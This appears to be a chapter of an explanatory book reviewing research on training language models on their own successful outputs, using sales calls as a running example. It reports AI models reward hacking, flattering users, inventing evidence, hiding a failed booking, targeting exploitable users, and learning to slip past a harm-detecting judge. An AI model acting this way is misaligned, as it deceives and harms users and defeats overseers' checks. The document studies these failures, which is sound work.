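Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can attach a heart to a reply. They do this for about 0.1 per cent of messages, but Meta has enough users for such a rare reaction to be useful. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

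The team then used this reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, the reward model scored them, and the model trained on the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this rejection fine-tuning. It selects a model's own outputs by outcome, using predicted hearts instead of sales. Choosing among four replies once can make a behavior at most four times as common, but Meta repeated the selection over roughly 10,000 training steps, so that limit doesn't apply to the final model.

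Han and colleagues also trained the model for helpfulness and safety, using separate reward models, and penalised it for drifting too far from the starting model. They tried two weights for hearts and randomly assigned real users to the resulting versions. Each version answered at least a million messages.

| | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
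| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the low weight and 28 per cent at the high one. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 per cent to about 19. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 and 16 per cent respectively, but they come from another reward model, so it's hard to say how much worse users would find the replies.

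The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The high-weight version began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!". In one conversation it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

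The spread of "bye" is roughly what the odds-times-lift rule would predict. In the training data, messages containing the word were about twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, which is a lift of about 2. One round of filtering by real hearts would therefore raise their share from 0.72 to 1.4 per cent, and a second would raise it to 2.8 per cent. Meta didn't train the model in rounds like these, so the exact match with the high-weight version is partly luck.

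Users probably gave those hearts for the conversations that came before the goodbyes. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation they have enjoyed, so the farewell is credited with what preceded it, as "you're welcome" can be on a crisis line. A model that learns to say goodbye early is rewarded without providing a conversation the user enjoys.

This experiment, too, measured warmth. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. They didn't report whether the trained versions agreed more with users' mistakes, so we can't tell from the study whether those versions learned the extreme agreement that other models have learned from simulated users. The reward model tended to score justified refusals low, because people seldom react well to them.

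### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious problem with user reactions. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, said that too much focus on short-term feedback had made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

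The thumbs data is therefore one of several possible causes. OpenAI calls its assessment early, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data. But OpenAI knows far more about the training than any outsider, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of a signal it still considers useful.

OpenAI selected for user approval both when it trained the model and when it decided to release it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

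### Do people prefer agreement to the truth?

How far approval pushes a model towards misleading agreement depends on what people approve of. Developers often collect approval by showing someone two replies and asking which is better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 such pairs for 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs.

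Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, but truthful replies also had an advantage. No feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A reply with the strongest feature would therefore be chosen over one without it about 56 per cent of the time, or roughly 1.3 times as often as the other reply.

The researchers also used 266 common misconceptions to compare corrections with sycophantic replies that argued persuasively for the user's mistake. Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic had trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also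 tended to prefer explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that a good argument for a falsehood can fool people, but not that people enjoy being agreed with. Someone who does hold a misconception might find the sycophantic reply even more appealing.

Choosing the best reply doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick one. This made the replies more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, about 75 per cent of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. So in about half of those cases, the reward model chose a sycophantic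 reply although a truthful one was available. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began.

Both of these tests concern misleading agreement, but the analysis of 15,000 pairs mixes it with fair agreement, since a user's beliefs may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by grading the user's claim as well as the reply. It examined three collections of human choices, which came from paid workers (HH-RLHF, also used by Sharma and colleagues), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and raters in five countries (Community Alignment).

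| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

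The gap is the share of cases in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. When the replies differed, the more agreeable one had a lift of about 1.4 in the first two collections and 1.1 in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

Chatbot Arena's visitors were the exception when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. They favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, which implies a lift of at least 1.6 for that reply. The two replies usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better in other ways. Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable reply on such claims. Selecting by approval could therefore increase or reduce misleading agreement, depending on who gives the approval and what the conversations are about.

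### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit misleading agreement from models. Across 14 models from several companies, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. When the researchers added a short profile of the user before the message, the rate rose for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. Because the messages were designed to elicit this behaviour, the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which compares four models through their apps and through the interface that developers use, suggests that laboratory tests also may not match what app users see.

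Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. It matched users' stated views 72 to 80 per cent of the time on questions where 50 per cent would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer to factual questions, the model's final answer was correct 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent when its instructions put accuracy first. In a quarter of 1,591 personal conflicts, it told each side separately that they weren't in the wrong.

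Selection by human approval may explain less of models' flattery than many researchers assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after training on preferred replies. The preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

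Scores on the two main kinds of test moved in different directions during fine-tuning. In one kind, models earn points for validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's framing, so it partly measures warmth. Their scores rose from 41–53 per cent to 75–84 per cent. The other kind counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, which is plainly misleading agreement. All three models did this less often after fine-tuning than at the very start, although one had improved much more before fine-tuning and then lost most of that gain.

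Human approval may still have played a part earlier. Other AI models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and their developers had already trained them on preferences. If those models had picked up sycophancy from human ratings, copying them would pass it on without anyone selecting for approval again. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence. Either way, a firm that trains one of these models on its own best-rated calls would start with one that is already quite agreeable.

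### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

A developer who selects for warmth may also get sycophancy. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite this experiment, and their own work suggests one way this could happen.

Researchers asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". An AI judge then used the instructions to train versions of a small Llama model. Across 20 values, these models agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained to do the opposite. For supportiveness,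 the difference was 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. Among values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

People don't say why they click a heart, so it is harder to tell whether they are rewarding a kind tone or the absence of an objection. Naveed and Fain ran into this difficulty when they had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people's average satisfaction was 3.76 with the version that put accuracy first and 4.41 with the ordinary model. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less and found it less respectful. Its instructions were to stay respectful, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way it came across.

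The other two versions were told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and people rated neither significantly higher than the ordinary model. So selecting the most satisfying conversations would have removed many of those with the accuracy-first version, but there is no sign that it would have favoured extreme flattery over the ordinary kind. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions.

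### Advice that people like and that harms them

Misleading agreement can also make people behave worse towards others. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The effects appeared across a broad population, not only among people who might seem vulnerable.

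In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who hears only their own side has little reason to rate the advice poorly, and the friend or partner they have fallen out with can't rate it. If a developer kept conversations because users rated them highly or came back afterwards, the training data would contain more of the advice that left people unwilling to make up with the other person.

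## What happens when a model is retrained on its own successes?

Meta's assistant developed its habit of saying goodbye because its developers repeatedly trained it on whichever of its own replies were most likely to earn a heart. A sales firm could do something similar by having its model make calls and then retraining it on the calls that end in a sale.

Filtering human recordings can't spread a lie that no seller told, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence. If it makes enough calls, some will contain new lies, and those calls may end in sales. Retraining on the successful calls then makes any lie that helps sales more common each round. If a lie doubles the chance of a sale (a lift of 2), it would spread from one call in a thousand to about half of the model's calls in ten rounds.

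### One round with simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models on the models' own most popular messages. The models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each have about 8 billion parameters. They wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The researchers instructed them to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

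For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, each with a short biography, who chose between the messages. Some of these people were film characters. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular message and discarded the other. This is rejection fine-tuning, but they describe only one round of it, on 1,024 items per task.

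They then had GPT-4o check what the models wrote about 1,024 new items per task, before and after training.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.43% | +57% | 2.28% to 2.41% | +6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% to 30.01% | +12% | 23.02% to 24.45% | +6% |
| Numbers not in the source, in campaign statements | 5.70% to 6.97% | +22% | 5.08% to 6.41% | +26% |
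| Encouragement of unsafe acts, in social media posts | 1.60% to 1.69% | +6% | 0.98% to 1.24% | +27% |
| Numbers not in the source, in social media posts | 1.66% to 3.97% | +139% | 7.78% to 6.64% | −15% |

The relative changes make some small differences look large. Qwen's 57 per cent rise in misrepresentation is from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. On a rough calculation, the rise in Qwen's social media posts with unsupported numbers, from about 17 to about 41, is the only change in the table that is clearly too big to be chance. Still, nine of the ten rates rose. If training had no effect and the rates were independent, a split that uneven would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. The rates aren't fully independent, so this is suggestive at best.

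El and Zou call the last row "disinformation", but they checked only whether a message contained figures missing from the source. This check would flag a true figure that the model remembered and miss a false claim without a number.

Dishonesty also explained little of the models' success. Llama's new sales pitches won 56.3 per cent of head-to-head comparisons with those of its untrained version, while its misrepresentation rate rose by only 0.13 percentage points. Even if all the extra misleading pitches had won over every customer, they would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to the win rate. Qwen's new pitches won 50.1 per cent of the time, so its extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales.

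El and Zou tried a second method, which also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. On average, it produced slightly larger gains and a similar amount of bad behaviour. Their summary pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama trained with the second method and the rise from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning.

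A repeat of the experiment used a different audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. After rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation and populist language rose again in both models. Unsupported numbers in social media posts had shown the largest effect in the table with the original audience, but with this one they fell by 12 per cent for Qwen and 25 per cent for Llama.

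### Many rounds with users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues found far larger changes in an older study, in which they repeated the selection many times and used simulated users who approved of harmful replies. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well almost all the time because of its safety training, and placed it in four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
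|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket | Hiding that the booking had failed, which the user couldn't see | To say the booking had worked, talk the user out of it, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice | Getting the user to make the choice, which they then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
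| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

In one therapy example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. Williams and colleagues then trained the model to make the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations more likely and the worst-rated sixteenth less likely, and used the new version for the next round.

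A typical round used 160 conversations from each simulated environment, so only ten became good examples. If one of the 160 contained a lie and got a top rating, lying would appear in 0.6 per cent of the conversations but 10 per cent of the good examples. This helps explain how behaviour the original model almost never showed could become established within a few rounds.

This method differs slightly from outcome filtering, which uses no bad examples. But Williams and colleagues first tried a version that fine-tuned the model only on the best conversations from each round. It led to similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so a model can learn these tactics from its successes alone.

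### Finding the users who could be exploited

The researchers doubted that most people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so they ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users did, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating the others properly.

Selection made those few users much more important. If Williams and colleagues pooled the examples from all users and took the best sixteenth, the exploitable 2 per cent of users could have supplied up to 32 per cent of the good examples.

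The model had notes on each user from earlier conversations, and these described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which was an unusually obvious clue. In follow-up tests where half the users were exploitable, the researchers replaced this clue with an arbitrary one, so that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target the gullible ones. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.

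In another test, conversations with both kinds of user began with identical information, so the model could tell the users apart only from what they said later. The model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of its conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with the others. It targeted users poorly, so it also harmed some who wouldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

Standard safety tests mostly missed the harmful behaviour. Two of the tests measured sycophancy, for example by checking whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a different one. A third measured how often the model produced toxic text. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, even when every user in training had been exploitable. When only 2 per cent of users had been exploitable, the scores were no different. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered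 the harmful behaviour. Similarly, an auditor who counts false deadlines across all calls can miss that a seller is targeting susceptible customers.

Much of this depends on the researchers' choice to write simulated users who rewarded harm and a booking system that always failed. The study shows that repeated selection can lead a model to find and exploit this kind of approval, but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough for this to happen. The 2 per cent result supports this for therapy, but they didn't run the same test in the other settings.

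### What later experiments found

More recent experiments used reinforcement learning to reward models for persuading or bargaining well, without building in a preference for harmful replies. Reinforcement learning pushes models harder towards the reward than fine-tuning on successes does.

The closest of these is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which used records of trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence. After each of three speeches, another AI model, playing a juror, gave the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose.

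The smaller prosecutor raised a stubborn juror's probability, which started at 10 per cent, by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a stubborn juror led the smaller model to fabricate evidence in nearly all trials, compared with 73 per cent after training against a neutral one.

In this game, dishonesty did seem to help. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 trials, correcting for the strength of each case, the model and the instructions. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most closely associated with a conviction. Logical argument was also associated with success, so the reward didn't favour only bad behaviour. These are correlations, and the juror wasn't human. Studies with human participants found much less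 sign that manipulation helps to change opinions.

As training continued, the prosecutors got worse at recognising their own invented evidence as false, even when the researchers asked them about it outside the trial. Some of the fabrications may therefore not have been lies, and a model could become less truthful without deliberate deception. Whether the deception is deliberate affects how to fix the problem, but a false claim harms a customer who acts on it in either case.

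In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for profit when it haggled over cheap groceries and household goods with an untrained copy of itself. Training the seller raised the average price by 35 to 47 per cent of the gap between the lowest price it could accept and the most the buyer should pay. The seller's honesty score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by up to 0.72 points. With one training method, the average price was so high that the buyer lost money.

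It is less clear how much the dishonesty contributed. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let the two sides exchange offers but not messages, the trained buyer's advantage almost vanished. The trained seller still got higher prices, but in one condition it closed only 2.5 per cent of deals, compared with 63 per cent when it could write messages. Messages helped both, but the seller's higher prices came mainly from tougher offers.

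A third experiment showed no clear rise in lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service models that have a business reason to deny people something they are owed, such as a refund. Each model first answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to, so a later denial can't be explained by ignorance. Across 18 models, the average lying rate was about 25 per cent. GPT-5.5 never lied in this test, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases.

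The researchers then fine-tuned open models. Training them towards outcomes that favoured the company didn't significantly increase lying, while training them on the most honest of several attempts significantly reduced it. The training was light and used few conversations, so the researchers could have missed a moderate increase. Lying may also have been less necessary, because the models could carry out the option the company preferred. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that any reward for business success makes a model lie more.

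Together, these results support the main finding of Williams and colleagues, that training on outcomes can teach a model to deceive, and extend it to rewards that nobody designed to favour harm. They also show that such training doesn't always lead to deception. Deception seems most likely when it works on the listener and the model has no equally good honest way to succeed.

### Does the habit spread to other tasks?

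A model that learns to invent deadlines on sales calls might also start lying when it handles complaints. Williams and colleagues found that their models behaved badly on new topics within the same setting, and sometimes in other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky choices also falsely told users that their bookings had gone through, although its training included no bookings.

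Wei and colleagues found something similar when they tested their prosecutor models in two new roles, a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. In both roles, the models invented substantially more claims than they had before training, and the larger model invented more than twice as many. All these tasks involve persuasion, so it isn't very surprising that the behavior spread.

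Other researchers have found much wider effects from fine-tuning on bad examples, even when the examples weren't selected by outcome. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to behave unethically in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, looked for the same effect on honesty. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on flawed code, mathematics or medical advice, then tested whether it would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. On one part of the test, models trained on correct mathematics scored 56.9 for honesty, compared with 34.3 for those trained on incorrect mathematics. For correct and incorrect medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. Most other comparisons also showed lower honesty after training on flawed data, though on another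 part of the test the models trained on incorrect mathematics did not become less honest.

Sales recordings would mix good conduct with bad, so a further experiment by Hu and colleagues, which added varying amounts of bad medical advice to ordinary training data, is more relevant. When 1 per cent of the examples were bad, one Qwen model's honesty score fell by 25 per cent from its level before fine-tuning, and Llama's fell by 8 per cent. Llama's results on a different test of deception were less consistent. Its deception rate was 25.7 per cent with no bad examples, 21.1 per cent when they made up a twentieth of the data, 30.6 per cent at three-tenths and 26.7 per cent at half.

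Hu and colleagues also trained models on the models' own conversations with simulated users, some of whom held biased views. They report that dishonesty increased significantly even when only 10 per cent of the users were biased. The training loop is similar to the one Williams and colleagues studied, and the result suggests that a small group of users can affect a model's honesty outside the conversations it trained on.

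Other studies have found the wider effect less dependable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually mastered the task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour was broad but varied a lot between test questions.

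These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Hu and colleagues, whose models were much smaller. This may be partly because the teams measured different things, since a model can become less honest under pressure without becoming generally unethical. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate hides such differences, and notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

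The effect of training a model on sales calls is therefore uncertain. False deadlines appeared in 18.2 per cent of the broadband firm's successful calls, far more than the 1 per cent of bad examples that affected Qwen. But a false deadline is only a sentence or two in an otherwise ordinary conversation, whereas an incorrect medical answer may be wrong throughout. The evidence that the habit would spread to other kinds of persuasion is better than the evidence that it would make the model dishonest in general.

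### How far to trust simulated audiences

In all the experiments described here on repeated selection or reinforcement learning, the audience during training was another AI model. Chen's comparison of sales chats showed that simulated customers are easier to win over than real ones. Simulated customers also don't cancel a contract a month later or warn their friends about the seller.

A model can even learn to exploit the simulation. After training, one of Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors told the juror, "I urge you to update your belief". This wording would be odd in a real courtroom, but it suits a simulated juror that has to report its belief as a number.

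There is some evidence that gains made in simulation carry over to other audiences. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model to persuade one AI listener, and it also became more persuasive when other AI models played the listener. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. But the participants only said which description made them more likely to buy. They never received the product, so they could not discover a false claim and punish it.

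AI models also did most of the judging. In the Old Bailey experiment, the same model played the juror and counted the prosecutor's misdeeds, so any blind spot would have affected both the reward and the measurement. El and Zou had people check 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each kind of behaviour. The people mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but it missed several cases of unsafe encouragement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a second AI judge, which gave different scores but confirmed that training made the models less honest.

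The trained models were also small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 27 billion, but the models that companies deploy are often far more capable. A more capable model might find more honest ways to succeed, or it might be better at spotting people it could deceive.

### What carries over to human recordings

Selecting conversations only by outcome favours whichever tactic raises the success rate most, whether people or models hold the conversations. A model can also learn whom to target if the recordings contain enough examples and visible cues.

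Williams and colleagues' model went from almost no harmful behaviour to a great deal because each round added new conversations and selected from them again, so the extreme results do not carry over to a single round.

El and Zou's experiment is a better guide to what one round can do, and no rate in their table rose by more than 3.4 percentage points. But they kept one of every two messages, which can at most double how common a behaviour is. The broadband firm keeps 16.5 per cent of its calls, so a tactic could become up to six times as common.

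Recordings of human sellers can also contain more manipulation than a model's own pitches, even before selection. Only 0.91 per cent of Qwen's original sales pitches contained a misrepresentation, so keeping the better of two could raise the rate to about 1.8 per cent at most. Selecting the firm's successful calls once raised the share with false deadlines from 10 to 18.2 per cent. When sellers behave worse than a safety-trained model, training once on their successes may teach a model more manipulation than a first round of training on its own successes.

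A firm can also move from one kind of training to the other without planning to. Once its model makes most of the calls, the next year's recordings will mostly be of the model. If the firm keeps only the calls that ended in a sale and retrains on them as before, each year adds another round of selection.

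## Does removing manipulative examples before training solve the problem?

A firm that retrains a model on its sales calls every year could also check how its sellers won each sale. This is called process filtering, and it keeps or removes demonstrations based on how the speaker behaved, whatever the result. For example, if the filter has a rule against lying, it removes a call in which the seller invented a deadline, even if the call ended in a sale.

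### From written rules to a cleaned training set

The firm first writes down what its sellers may not do. "Don't manipulate" is too vague for two people to apply the same way, so each rule has to describe something a reader can find in a transcript. Yue and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for their fifteen manipulation strategies. Their obfuscation rule, for example, covers a speaker who avoids a clear conclusion about a risk for two or more turns in a row. The broadband firm might forbid sellers to mention a deadline that isn't in its price list, or to ask a customer to buy again after two refusals.

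A person or a language model then reads the seller's turns and marks the ones that break a rule. Only the 1,650 calls that ended in a sale need checking, since the firm will discard the others. At ten minutes a call, checking them would still take 275 hours of listening, so the firm will be tempted to give the job to a model.

Next, the firm decides what to do about the marked turns. Dropping the whole call is simple, but it also discards the honest parts. Deleting only the lie leaves the customer saying "oh, then I'd better take it" in response to a statement that is no longer there. The firm could also keep the lie in the transcript as context without training the model to produce it, which is how it already treats the customer's words. Finally, it trains the model on what remains.

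### What a good judge leaves behind

Of the 1,650 sales, 300 contain a false deadline. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest calls, and the firm drops every flagged call. The firm then loses 270 calls with a false deadline and about 68 honest ones, leaving 30 and about 1,282. The tactic's share falls from 18.2 per cent to 2.3 per cent, well below the human sellers' rate of 10 per cent.

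The rule for outcome filtering needs only one more factor:

odds after both filters = odds before × lift × (share of bad calls missed ÷ share of honest calls kept).

In the example this is 1/9 × 2 × 0.10/0.95. The same formula gives the share of false deadlines the judge must catch to cancel the effect of selecting by sales. With a lift of 2 and the same rate of false alarms, a judge that caught 52.5 per cent of them would bring their share of the data back to 10 per cent, so even a mediocre judge is worth having. With a lift of 3.8, like that of the aggressive web page in the data-protection experiment, it would have to catch 75 per cent.

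If a call contains 20 seller turns and one flag is enough to drop it, the judge can wrongly flag only about 1 honest turn in 400 and still meet the limit on false alarms. If the firm instead kept flagged turns only as context, it would lose roughly 1 per cent of its training turns, compared with 20 per cent if it dropped whole calls.

All this assumes that the judge misses false deadlines at random, which is unlikely. It will more often miss the seller who says "I can't promise this price will still be here next week" while knowing that it will. Suppose 1 per cent of calls contain pressure that the judge can't tell from honest talk, also with a lift of 2. The firm then trains its model on the model's own calls, filtering each batch by sales and by the same judge.

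| Rounds of selection | Obvious false deadlines | Pressure the judge never notices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.5% |

After a fourth round, the unnoticed form would reach 13.9 per cent, which is higher than the starting figure for obvious deadlines. An auditor using the same judge would see only the improvement in the middle column.

### Four judges and a booking that failed

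Williams and colleagues tried process filtering in their experiments with simulated users, in which a model trained repeatedly on its best-rated conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before training, and they tested four versions. In the first, the judge classified the model's behaviour as harmful or not. In the second, it applied a written set of principles. In the third, it scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2. The fourth used the same classification as the first, but the researchers also added the vetoed conversations to the examples that the model learned to avoid.

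Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. Results were worst on the booking task, where the system always failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model stopped claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to steer the user away from booking at all, for instance by questioning whether the weather suited the trip. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect than the lie, which most users would eventually discover.

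The judge could read the failed booking attempt, and the researchers had told it that the user couldn't and that hiding an error was deception. It still often missed harmful conversations, both in this task and in the one where the model advised people on risky choices. GPT-4o-mini could count instances of steering when the researchers asked it about steering specifically, so the question they gave the judge may have been part of the problem.

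In the therapy and political tasks, the judge worked much better, and the conversations it let through were far milder than the model's usual output. The model still learned to behave harmfully. Williams and colleagues conclude that it can learn this from borderline cases alone. This is a worse sign for process filtering than the failure in the booking task, because a more accurate judge wouldn't obviously fix it. The firm would have to remove the doubtful calls too, which would also remove a good deal of ordinary selling.

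Commercial models may show the same drift towards subtlety. In 13,000 conversations with 13 models, Yue and colleagues never found a model denying facts the user had stated or clinging to an error the user had pointed out. Vague answers and shifting the blame onto the user were much more common. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes blatant tactics but not subtle ones, although they didn't compare models before and after such training.

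Williams and colleagues also tried adding good examples, using two public collections of preferred and rejected replies designed to make models safer. In the therapy task, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples. The added data did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. A likely reason is that good answers to other people's questions don't teach the model to drop a habit that appears only with certain users.

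### Why a single pass is safer

These results came from a loop in which every round favoured responses that pleased the user and got past the judge. That amounts to training the model to evade the judge, even though nobody intended it.

The broadband firm's sellers made their calls before there was a judge, so they had no reason to phrase their lies to get past it. The limit on how much outcome filtering can amplify a tactic also applies here. The firm keeps about 1,312 of 10,000 calls after both filters, so a tactic that the judge never notices can become at most 7.6 times as common. A tactic with a lift of 2 becomes only twice as common.

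Jones and Bergen argue that mistakes in detecting manipulation matter less when a system only monitors a model's messages than when it is used in training, because its judgements don't feed back into the model and the model has less chance to exploit the mistakes. Filtering human recordings once before training is close to that situation.

The advantage disappears if the sellers learn the rules. If the firm uses the same judge to decide bonuses, next year's recordings will contain whatever wording sells and passes the judge. The Indian insurance agents who got around a disclosure rule reacted in much the same way.

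### Right answers for the wrong reasons

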